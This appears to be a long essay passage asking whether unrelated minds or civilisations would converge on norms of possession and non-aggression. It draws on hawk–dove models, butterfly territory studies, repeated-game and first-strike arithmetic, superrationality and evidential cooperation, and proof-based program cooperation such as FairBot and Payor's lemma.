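The reverse rule may be stable in theory, but it is rare. One explanation is that holders usually have more to lose, since they may have built a nest or learned where the food is. Suppose the thing is worth 5 to the holder and 3 to the newcomer, an injury still subtracts 10, and the population starts out playing hawk 40 per cent of the time in either role. A holder then averages 2 by playing hawk and 1.5 by playing dove, while a newcomer averages 0.4 as a hawk and 0.9 as a dove. Holders do better as hawks and newcomers as doves, so the population drifts towards the possession rule. Maynard Smith and Parker reached the same conclusion for contests of endurance, in which the animal prepared to wait longer wins. The reverse rule could survive a difference in value if it was already established, but a population that had been ignoring the difference would not evolve towards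 the reverse rule.

Another explanation is that the reverse rule would lead to endless swapping. A newcomer that drives out a holder becomes the holder, and must then give way to the next newcomer. If every animal followed this rule, they would move too often to have time to breed. Maynard Smith had suggested this, but Kokko and colleagues say nobody had formally worked out its consequences before their model, which allowed swapping.

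Their model has owners, who breed, and "floaters", who have no territory. A floater can challenge an owner or wait for one to die. When many floaters fight, many of them die, so those who wait find a vacancy sooner, which makes waiting more attractive. Owners have no similar incentive to hold back, because a territory is more worth defending when fewer floaters challenge for it. Floaters therefore evolve restraint, while owners go on fighting.

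Despite the endless swapping, the reverse rule was stable wherever the possession rule was, but populations seldom reached it. Kokko and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of meeting, starting each population with everyone fighting. The reverse rule evolved in 10 cases, in which owners' background death rate averaged 44 times that of floaters. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592, and in the other 398 everyone went on fighting. Self-interested floaters kept fighting where life was short, vacancies were rare and fights were not very dangerous. Continued fighting is therefore a bigger problem than the reverse rule for the expectation that different minds will respect possession.

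The result can reverse when agents choose whom to meet. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) models agents who decide each round whom to visit and repeat choices that have brought high payoffs. Hosts cannot refuse visitors. When visits were random and the payoffs equal, about half of the populations settled on each rule. But when agents chose their hosts, most populations arrived at the reverse rule, being aggressive when away and yielding at home. This often happened even when the payoffs moderately favoured holders, because agents learn to visit hosts who tend to yield and to be aggressive when visiting. Foley and colleagues call this a host–guest norm and say it is common among humans.

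*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) concludes from such models that ownership can be a true convention when little is at stake, but rarely evolves in those conditions. It predominates when much is at stake, though because of the resource's value rather than by convention. This may help the prediction that unlike minds would converge on ownership, because a rule based on what holders stand to lose is less arbitrary than one based on luck.

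### Butterflies and spiders

In the summer of 1976, in Wytham Woods near Oxford, the zoologist Nick Davies noticed male speckled wood butterflies guarding patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they waited for females. When another male flew into a patch, the two spiralled upwards for a few seconds, and then the owner came back. Davies caught owners, let other males settle in the empty patches, and released the first owners again. The new owner won every time, even if it had held the patch for a few minutes and the old owner had held it for hours. Davies told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that the result shocked him. The butterflies seemed to use possession to settle contests, as people might use a coin toss.

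Davies now thinks he adopted that interpretation too quickly. The net might have weakened the old owners, though when he released them onto empty patches they soon took over again. Some researchers suggested that the owners had cooled down, but later studies cast doubt on that too. Davies suspects that in most species owners really are better fighters. He thinks his own butterflies gave up easily because patches were plentiful and most males eventually got one.

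Other researchers could not confirm the pattern. The University of Maryland's *Do ownership conventions really exist?* contrasts the English butterflies with Swedish ones, whose returning owners fought long battles and usually won. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that the butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue. According to Kokko and colleagues, Kemp and Wiklund found signs that the more aggressive males accumulate as residents. Leimar and McNamara cite an experiment in a large outdoor cage, where males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Oxford University Press now notes in its caption to a textbook film of the spiral flights that scientists have rejected the claim that the resident always wins.

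Maynard Smith thought attempts to show that owners value their territories more were usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. This is possible in the model, but that doesn't show what actually keeps intruders away. Observing more fights may not show it either, because intruders that respect ownership leave without fighting. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of cichlid fish that excluded such cases, although they made up 95 per cent of the total.

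The reverse rule is very rare in nature. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which newcomers attack and residents systematically retreat, the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and captive goldeye fish. The spider example is disputed, and they refer readers to *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) for another view of it. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* cautions that "the trick is to discover which game the animal is playing".

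Resident animals have an advantage in contests over territory, in species from sea urchins to mammals. These species probably did not all inherit the habit from one ancestor, so this is evidence that separate lineages arrive at the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence for a norm, since many residents may win because they are stronger or want the place more.

### Property without a lawgiver

The economist Robert Sugden applied this kind of reasoning to people. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) describes Sugden's example of two cars approaching each other on a road. The game has three equilibria, in which drivers all keep left, all keep right, or each choose at random. The third is fragile, because as soon as slightly more than half of the drivers keep left, everyone does better by keeping left, and more of them do so. Respect for possession could spread in the same way. Once holders stand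 firm a little more often than newcomers do, newcomers do better by giving way, and holders do better by standing firm even more often.

Sugden argued, in a line Crawford (2022) quotes, that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it". Order comes from expectations that reinforce themselves as self-interested people deal with each other repeatedly. Like Hume's, this account explains how each group at the spring might have acquired a rule at home, but if chance determines which habit takes hold, the two groups could arrive with opposite rules of possession.

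The economist Herbert Gintis relied less on chance. He started from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once it is theirs. *The evolution of private property* (Gintis, 2007) models the effect as respect for property without law or outside enforcement, and finds the same "natural" private property in animals that recognise whoever already occupies a territory. *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property* (Gintis, 2008) adds that no plausible cultural norm could have fostered the effect, so humans probably have a genetic predisposition to it that evolved before institutions existed to protect property.

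In a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, Gintis said that perhaps no test of the theory was "more elegant and unambiguous" than Davies's study of butterflies, which has since been challenged. The theory itself holds up fairly well, because several of the objections to Davies rely on the same idea, that holders care more about what they hold. Eswaran and Neary (2013) build a related model in which evolution makes possessors and producers value an object more, and so fight harder to keep it than an interloper does to take it.

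If Gintis is right, two humans already favour the possession rule over its reverse before they meet, because they share an endowment effect through common descent. A mind without that effect would lack this bias and need another reason to favour the holder, such as the work the holder had put into the thing.

People can develop a possession rule in an experiment, though they bring their experience of property with them. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), people controlled characters who gathered resources in a virtual world. When the resources lay in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win a fight. When the resources were spread evenly, damaging fights were rare and the rule did not appear. This agrees with Hume's view that people have no use for property where they can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

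Human property involves more than the deference to prior possession seen in butterflies' contests over patches of sun. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, treat such deference as the basis of property rights in general. But Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, objects that people seldom keep what they take from the environment. They usually pass it on to others in the community, to those in command, or to someone with a contractual title. Even if every intelligent species let holders keep things, we would still know little about who ends up with them.

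### Peace between agents who will meet again

Non-aggression is a rule about who attacks first. Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper favoured a strategy close to it, called "retaliator", which begins with harmless display and fights seriously only if the opponent does. Leimar and McNamara trace the idea to Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. Maynard Smith and Parker later reported that under the same conditions a population can instead settle into a mixture of hawks and "bullies", who attack but run away if the other fights back. Which pattern evolves depends on how the animals' ancestors behaved.

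For agents who can remember and plan, the usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each day two groups decide whether to raid each other. If neither raids, each gets a payoff of 3. If one raids a peaceful neighbour, it gets 5 and the neighbour gets 0. If both raid, each gets 1. On any single day, a group does better by raiding, whatever the other group does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

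Suppose, though, that each group keeps the peace until the other raids it, and from then on raids every day. Let δ be the value today of a payoff due tomorrow, as a fraction of the same payoff today. Keeping the peace forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A group that raids gets 5 today and 1 on every day after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

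and therefore when δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.9 peace is worth 30 and raiding 14. At δ = 0.3 peace is worth about 4.3 and raiding about 5.4, so the truce fails.

δ depends on the chance of meeting again as well as on patience. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the groups will meet again, and each values tomorrow at 90 per cent of today, then δ is 0.45 and neither has reason to refrain from raiding. Two caravans that expect never to see each other again have a δ near zero. Restraint also fails if both groups know which day will be their last together. Nobody can punish a raid on that day, so both will raid then, which leaves them nothing to lose by raiding the day before, and so on back to the first day.

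Even patient groups may not find peace, because raiding every day is also an equilibrium. If the neighbour is going to raid regardless, restraint gains nothing. The choice between conditional peace and constant raiding then resembles Lewis's stag hunt, and the better choice depends on how likely the neighbour is to be peaceful. At δ = 0.6, starting peacefully is better only if that chance is above one half. At δ = 0.9, the chance need only be above one in seventeen, because a long peace is worth much more than the single bad day it risks. Strangers with a long future together therefore have reason to start peacefully even when they doubt that the other will.

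A forum post, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, uses the repeated game to defend Critch's claim that many kinds of minds would respect boundaries. Its example is a poker player who tricks others into revealing information. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for another, and in the long run everyone moves to tables that keep the norms. The argument assumes that players can go elsewhere, but two groups who depend on the only spring for miles cannot. Even the ability to choose one's company does not always protect boundaries. In the model of Foley and colleagues, visitors who could choose their hosts ended up with those who would let them take over.

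### A decisive first strike

Repetition keeps the peace only if the victim survives to retaliate. Imagine instead that two equally strong groups each hold half of everything, and that a surprise attack either destroys the other side or destroys the attacker. War ruins 20 per cent of the total, and the winner takes the remaining 80. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the attacker can expect 0.8p, against 0.5 if it stays at peace. Attacking pays when

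0.8p > 0.5,

that is, when p is above 62.5 per cent. If surprise gave no advantage, p would be 50 per cent and an attack would be worth only 0.4. An advantage of a little over twelve percentage points is enough to end the peace.

More patience does not help here. If the winner gets its 80 per cent every day from then on, and a group at peace gets its 50 per cent every day, a longer future multiplies both by the same amount. In the repeated game, the threat of later punishment deterred attacks, but a decisive strike removes the group that would carry it out.

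Nor are the groups safe whenever p is below 62.5 per cent, because each may fear that the other will strike. Take p = 60 per cent. An attack on a peaceful neighbour is worth 0.48, slightly less than peace. But a group that waits and suffers an attack can expect only 0.32, and if both attack at once, each can expect 0.4. If q is the chance that the other attacks, striking first is better when

0.48(1 − q) + 0.4q > 0.5(1 − q) + 0.32q,

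which comes to q > 0.2. A group that would prefer peace should therefore attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will. The other can work this out too, and may become more likely to attack as a result. Between groups that can't talk, it is hard to see what would calm either of them, unless it were something visible, such as walls that made surprise less useful.

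### Unequal power

A large difference in strength undermines the possession rule first. With a prize of 4 and an injury loss of 10, a newcomer facing a holder who is sure to fight gains by attacking if its chance of winning is above 10/14 (about 71 per cent). A newcomer with an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 1.2 from the fight, while the holder expects to lose 7.2 and would do better to leave. The strong can then take from the weak, and the rule restrains only those too weak to gain by attacking anyway.

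Non-aggression depends on how far each side's holdings match its power. A group with a 90 per cent chance of winning the war described above can expect 72 per cent of the total from it, so it will attack if it holds only half but not if it already holds 75 per cent. In the second case the weaker group will also prefer peace, because it can expect only 8 per cent from a war. Any division that gives the stronger side between 72 and 92 per cent is better for both than fighting. An unequal division can therefore be peaceful, but a rule that each side keeps what it has will not last if the stronger side has much less than it could expect to win by fighting.

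Giving land to the stronger group to prevent a war can also make that group more likely to win one. Suppose the weaker group gives up land until the stronger holds its 75 per cent, and the extra land raises the stronger group's chance of victory to 95 per cent. War is now worth 76 per cent to the stronger group, which is more than it holds, so it again has a reason to attack.

The weaker group can do better, even if it can't win, by making conquest less rewarding. If it could pollute the spring as it lost, so that war destroyed half of the total, the stronger group could expect only 45 per cent from attacking and would accept an equal share.

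In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined a rational species living among us that was too weak ever to make us feel its resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat such creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. Agents that cared only for their own ends would not even treat them gently.

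## Would agents that never meet have reason to follow it?

A civilisation that can never reach us is in the same position as Hume's weak species, because it can't make us feel its resentment. It can't reward us either. The groups at the spring had reasons to hold back, such as the risk of injury or the hope of a long truce, but none of these apply here. Some decision theorists think we could still have a reason to take its interests into account, based either on how similar its reasoning is to ours or on what each side could prove about the other.

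### Reasoning from similarity

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked some friends and colleagues by letter to play a kind of prisoner's dilemma. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version. Twenty people each send back the letter C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting one another. Each C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. But whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting.

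Hofstadter argued that the players should cooperate if they know that they all reason alike. Careful reasoning will lead them all to the same answer, so the real choice is between $38 and $5. He compared the players to schoolchildren, who work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing an answer. He called this idea superrationality.

A player can't use the argument to get special treatment. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt that rule. But each of them would also like an exemption, so if Dennis exempts himself, he should expect them to do the same.

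Real agents are rarely exact copies, so it matters how similar they have to be. Take the payoffs from the raiding game, but let two agents play it only once, without ever meeting. Let p be the chance that the other's choice matches one's own, whichever choice one makes. Cooperating then brings 3 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Defecting brings 1 with probability p and otherwise 5. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

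3p > p + 5(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Two agents who each toss a coin will match half the time even if they have nothing in common, so the baseline is 50 per cent. Suppose a stranger either reasons exactly as you do or tosses a coin. The chance of a match exceeds 5/7 only if the chance that the stranger reasons as you do is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, which is a lot to assume about a single unknown mind.

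Cooperation is easier to justify with more players. In the 20-player game, cooperating costs you $5 and each additional cooperator brings you $2, so your choice must be evidence of more than two and a half additional cooperators. That requires your cooperating to raise the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by about 13 percentage points. With a thousand other players, the required increase is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

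The argument also depends on the agents not knowing too much about each other's choices. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the replies tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you have no reason to cooperate. If every player hears something similar, they all defect and end up poorer than if they had heard nothing. Agents that never meet are unlikely to have this problem.

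### Why causal decision theorists disagree

According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. Your choice has no causal effect on the other player's, and defecting leaves you better off whatever they choose. On this view, anyone who cooperates because of the 5/7 calculation is mistaking evidence that the other player will cooperate for a way of making them cooperate.

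Causal theorists support this with medical examples, such as one from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10 per cent of those who do not. Researchers discover a gene that causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups, and it would be foolish to avoid it just because chewing is a sign of having the gene. Causal theorists think people make the same mistake if they cooperate because doing so is a sign that others cooperate.

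Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that one takes it. Its defenders answer the gum example by arguing that the gene presumably works by giving people a craving, and that someone who refuses gum because of the study does not learn from refusing whether they have the craving. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on. In Hofstadter's game, the players share the reasoning itself, so the connection between their choices cannot be explained away like this.

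They also argue that two identical, deterministic agents in the same situation can't choose differently, so neither can get the 5 that makes defection tempting, only 3 or 1. This seems to me a good reply for exact copies. It is weaker for agents that are merely alike, because all four outcomes are then possible and the causal argument's comparison between them applies again.

Causal theorists can sometimes reach the same result by planning ahead. Someone who knows that a machine will copy them tonight, and that they will play against the copies tomorrow, has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating, because the copies will inherit the commitment. This method does not extend to a distant civilisation, because it is not a copy of anyone's future self.

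The dispute matters for convergence because the evidential argument works only if both agents accept it. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box behind. About 30 per cent would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Human philosophers who have read the same papers disagree about this, so we can't assume that every advanced mind would accept the evidential argument.

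### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. He applied it to the universe as a whole, which, if it is large enough, probably contains many agents who think about such questions much as we do but care about different things. Writers now call cooperation with them evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

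Suppose one civilisation cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains within its reach. It could use the same resources either to gain 1 more unit by its own standard or to produce 100 units of what other civilisations value, such as art and science. A distant civilisation that cares about art has almost run out of interesting things to make, but could relieve a lot of suffering with few resources. If the two reason alike, the first can take its own generosity as evidence that the second will be generous too, even though neither will ever observe what the other does.

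You might help a civilisation that can do nothing for your goals, because helping it is evidence that others, who can help your goals, will act the same way. A weak civilisation that reasons this way would therefore have some protection, unlike the creatures in Hume's example.

Oesterheld relies on large numbers to make up for weak similarity. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents ignored such arguments, the remainder might still number a billion. If your cooperation made each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you could expect 10 million more cooperators. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do, but Oesterheld expects them to be rare. Agents also can't all be one another's opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

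A large number of cooperators is not enough to make cooperation worthwhile, though. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats each civilisation as having a type, which covers its values and circumstances. When a civilisation compromises, it has to assume that others of its own type will compromise too, and will therefore do less for the values they share. It gains only if

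An agent that never meets the others has reason to follow the norm if it expects to gain more from other types following it than to lose from its own type following it. The expected gain is the probability it assigns to other types multiplied by what they would add to its goals. The expected loss is the probability it assigns to its own type multiplied by what its own type would give up.

Here "belief" means the probability that a randomly chosen distant civilisation has a given type. A civilisation has nothing to trade if it is certain that all others share its values, and nobody to trade with if it thinks that no others exist or that they do not reason as it does.

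Treutlein worked through an example with two types that have equal resources and different goals. In one version, a civilisation has to quadruple the resources it spends on a goal to double what it achieves. The table gives the results of the best equal compromise for different strengths of belief.

| Each type's belief in the other | Resources each gives to the other's goal | Gain compared with no cooperation |
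|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain falls much faster than the belief does. A civilisation that doubts the other type expects fewer partners, and since those partners have similar doubts, each of them also gives less. Treutlein found that the gain falls more slowly if the returns to resources diminish faster. He also suggested that the same beliefs can include doubts about whether others reason similarly. The gain from cooperating with minds that probably do not reason as we do would then be about as small as the one in the bottom row.

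In an ordinary equilibrium of Treutlein's model, each civilisation pursues only its own goals, because nothing it does affects how the others act. Treutlein therefore used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. Agents have beliefs about what everyone will do, including how each agent's choice is related to the others'. An agent uses these beliefs to predict what the others will do if it takes a given action, and so what payoff to expect. The beliefs form a dependency equilibrium if everyone is believed to choose only actions with the highest expected payoff. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of this kind. So can any arrangement that leaves some types better off than the ordinary equilibrium and none worse off. The idea explains how cooperation could be stable, but not why agents would hold the beliefs that support it.

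### Cooperation by proof

Two agents might not need to be similar if each could work out what the other will do. One could try simulating the other, but if both do this, each has to simulate itself being simulated, and so on without end. Critch's case for norms between distant civilisations depends partly on avoiding this by having them write arguments about each other rather than simulate each other.

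Researchers have studied the problem with computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's code. One simple program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies will cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Economists call this a program equilibrium. It is fragile because two programs that do the same thing will defect against each other if their code differs.

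*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no defector can exploit it. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

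The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □x for the statement that a proof of x exists. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

If the system proves □x → x, then it proves x.

In words, if the system can prove that x would be true if x were provable, then it can prove x itself. Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Both programs can read the following facts off the code:

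- □B → A, because the first cooperates if it can prove that the second will;
- □A → B, for the same reason the other way round.

A proof of "A and B" would also prove each half, so both programs would cooperate. If x stands for "A and B", the system has therefore proved □x → x. By Löb's theorem it also proves x, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. They don't settle on mutual defection because a FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation.

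Real programs can't search for ever. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, and it still gives cooperation. James Payor later found a shorter route, which Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains for a group. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it really will. Payor's lemma is:

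If the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

The condition is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines.

| Line | Statement | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy | True of any statement x |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group verifies that it cooperates, it verifies that it is trustworthy | Line 1 is provable, so a proof of its first part yields a proof of its second |
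| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group verifies that it is trustworthy | Line 4 has a proof |
| 6 | x | The group cooperates | Lines 3 and 5 |

According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), the proof that uses Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. Neither that proof nor the one that uses Payor's method involves an endless chain of agents imagining each other. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes the reasoning behind Payor's method as "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done".

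This supports Critch's argument that proof takes less computation than simulation, though simulations can also be made to stop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs run an average of 20 rounds of simulation before one cooperates outright, and then both cooperate. Twenty nested simulations of a civilisation would take an enormous amount of computation, while Payor's proof fits on a page. But the proof starts from the assumption in line 3, and showing that an actual civilisation satisfies it would require knowing a great deal about how that civilisation makes decisions.

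The proof results also do not show that reasoning alone leads to cooperation. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. FairBots cooperate with each other because somebody designed them to cooperate when they can prove that the other program will.

### What the agents must have in common

Programs can differ a lot and still cooperate. Oesterheld's note compares FairBot, two other programs that search for proofs, and the one that simulates its opponent. Any two of these four cooperate, given suitable settings. The program that cooperates only with copies of itself doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any of them. Barasz and colleagues add that two FairBots can cooperate even if their logical systems contradict each other, provided both systems can prove everything provable in some shared system strong enough for the argument.

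Other differences do prevent cooperation. One of Oesterheld's four programs, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so that it can take advantage of opponents that cooperate with anyone. If it requires 99 per cent certainty of this, it will defect against the simulating program, which has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating even with a program that always defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. The first defects and the second cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first would get 5 and the second nothing, although they differ only in what they do when they find no proof.

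Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem "very fragile", because a small difference in the strength of the agents' logic can prevent it and because the approach does not carry over well to probabilities. The post describes Payor's lemma as more promising in this respect, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) proposes a probabilistic version. This would be useful to distant agents, who could hardly be certain about one another.

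They would still have to observe one another's decision procedures. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who receive only partial information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If the players don't choose their programs at random, only outcomes that were already stable in the ordinary game can then be stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

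A civilisation that only infers the existence of others is in this situation. Nothing it does changes what the others infer about it, so they can't make their cooperation depend on its conduct. Ruins or distant light would reveal a little more, but probably not how their makers decide whether to cooperate. Proof therefore adds little to the reasons agents that never meet have to cooperate, unless they have some unusual access to each other's minds. Those reasons come mostly from similarity.

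The agents need not share goals. Oesterheld's 2017 paper argues that an agent can use evidential decision theory whatever it values. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on this, because agents with the same goals would have little to trade. But your choice is evidence only about agents who would act for the same reasons. If you cooperate because of superrationality, that is not evidence about what someone who finds superrationality ridiculous will do. The agents can therefore have very different bodies, histories and desires, but not very different ways of making decisions.

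Even a civilisation that accepts all this has to guess whom to help. A partner must care about what happens in places it will never see, and outsiders must be able to discover and promote its values. Oesterheld suggests looking for clues in biological and cultural evolution, but he calls the resulting evidence weak. The members of Bostrom's cosmic host would have the same difficulty modelling one another's choices.

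The partners may not form a single group, either. Treutlein found that some compromises are unstable because a few of the parties could do better with an agreement of their own. Two civilisations can also cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and the third would then have no reason to follow their norm.

### Which norms this reasoning favours

Under ECL, agents should compromise between their values. Oesterheld argues that each cooperating agent should act as if it were maximising the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, although how to set the weights is disputed. This norm is about how to use resources, unlike a rule of possession. Civilisations that never meet can't take each other's property or attack each other, so rules about possession or attack wouldn't apply directly between them.

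The compromise could still affect how each agent treats its neighbours. Suppose a powerful group finds a weaker one living at the spring. If the powerful group's distant partners care about the weaker group's welfare or freedom, it has a reason to leave the weaker group the water. If the partners care only about beautiful paperclips, they might prefer it to take the spring and build a factory. Whether the compromise supported norms of possession and non-aggression would then depend on what most of the cooperating agents valued.

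The case for non-aggression is somewhat stronger than the case for possession. Oesterheld concludes that superrational agents should promote ordinary cooperation between those who can affect one another. This makes sense if wars destroy resources that many goals could use. But a quick conquest that destroyed little might increase the total, so the argument does not rule out every attack.

Superrationality can also support peace more directly, when the agents who reason alike are themselves the ones who might fight. In the earlier example of a decisive first strike, suppose that a surprise attack succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worth 0.56, while mutual peace is worth 0.5 to each side. Mutual attack is worth 0.4, and a peaceful group that suffers an attack can expect 0.24. If m is the chance that the neighbour makes the same choice, peace is better when

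0.5m + 0.24(1 − m) > 0.4m + 0.56(1 − m),

which comes to m > 0.76. Two groups that are similar enough could therefore keep the peace even though neither could count on surviving to retaliate. Two groups with different origins might well fall short of 76 per cent.

Unequal power makes this harder, because the stronger side already knows it is stronger. In the earlier war example, a group with a 90 per cent chance of winning could expect 72 per cent of everything from an attack, and its victim 8 per cent. A group that did not yet know which side it would be on could expect an average of 40 per cent if the stronger side attacked, and 50 per cent if both sides kept the peace and had equal shares, so it would choose peace for both positions. Some decision theorists, including Oesterheld, think an agent should keep following the policy it would have chosen before it learned its position, which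 they call being updateless. An updateless group would leave its weaker neighbour alone, even though it could expect to gain 22 percentage points by attacking. But this is an even stronger assumption to make about an unknown mind than superrationality, because the agent must give up an advantage it already knows it has.

Reasoning alike is not enough to lead two groups to the possession rule, because the reverse rule, under which the holder gives way, would also prevent a fight. Even a group confident that the other reasons as it does needs some reason to prefer one rule to the other.

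## Would they pick the same norm out of several that work

Two groups could each bring a workable rule to the spring and still fight, because their rules do not fit together. In the earlier contest for a prize of 4, groups that both follow the possession rule, or both follow its reverse, average 2 each. Groups with opposite rules average −0.5, and groups that ignore who arrived first average 1.2. So if m is the chance that both groups have the same rule, having a rule is an improvement only when

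2m − 0.5(1 − m) > 1.2,

which means that m must be above 0.68. Groups that chose their rule by tossing a coin would do better with no rule at all.

Norms other than non-aggression can also be stable. In the raiding game, lasting peace brings each group 3 a day. Suppose instead that by custom one group raids the other every fourth day without reprisal, and any other raid starts a permanent war. The raiders then average 3.5 a day and their victims 2.25. At δ = 0.9 the victims should still accept this, because even on the day of a raid the custom is worth about 21 to them and war only 10. A raid every fifth day would be stable as well. The folk theorems of game theory show that patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than constant conflict would.

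### Matching without labels

People often use labels to settle such choices, as when two friends meet at the only bridge in town. Agents with no shared background can use only the structure of the problem: the number of options, the value of each and what has happened so far.

Crawford and Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) studies players who want the same outcome and face the same choice repeatedly. Without a common language, players have to treat options they cannot tell apart in the same way, so at first they can only pick at random. With two options, they match half the time. Once they have matched, that precedent distinguishes the option they chose from the other, and they can use it as a focal point.

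A mismatch can also help players coordinate. If there are three options and one player picks A while the other picks B, C is the only option neither picked, so both can choose it next. People do not always notice such options. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found that people sometimes learn optimally when the task is simple and they have little information, but that complexity and irrelevant information hinder them.

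Goyal and Janssen (1996) argue in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that a precedent does not settle what to do next. After matching on A, the players could keep choosing A or alternate between A and B. They would stay coordinated if they both followed either plan, and the payoffs would be the same. Any finite history fits many patterns. Suppose the northern group reaches the spring first on Monday and drinks first. The northerners may learn that northerners drink first, and the southerners that whoever arrives first does. If the southern group arrives first on Tuesday, both groups will then expect to drink first. Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents must already share some convention before they can reason their way to another.

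### The odd lever

Agents without shared labels can sometimes use a difference in payoffs to coordinate. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each gets 1, and otherwise they get nothing. Without labels they can only guess, and they average 0.1. If one lever pays 0.9 instead, two strangers who both guess among the other nine match one time in nine and average 0.11. They do best by choosing the 0.9 lever, even though it pays least, because it is the only one with that payoff and both can identify it. They then get 0.9 every time.

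AI agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. The pair settles on one of the levers with a payoff of 1 rather than the lever with a payoff of 0.9, and a separately trained pair will usually have settled on a different one. In other-play, the training program randomly relabels the partner's options in each game, in any way that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Learning to pull the third lever is then nearly useless, because the partner's third lever could be any of the nine. Only one lever has a payoff of 0.9, so relabelling can't swap it with another, and the agent learns to pull that one.

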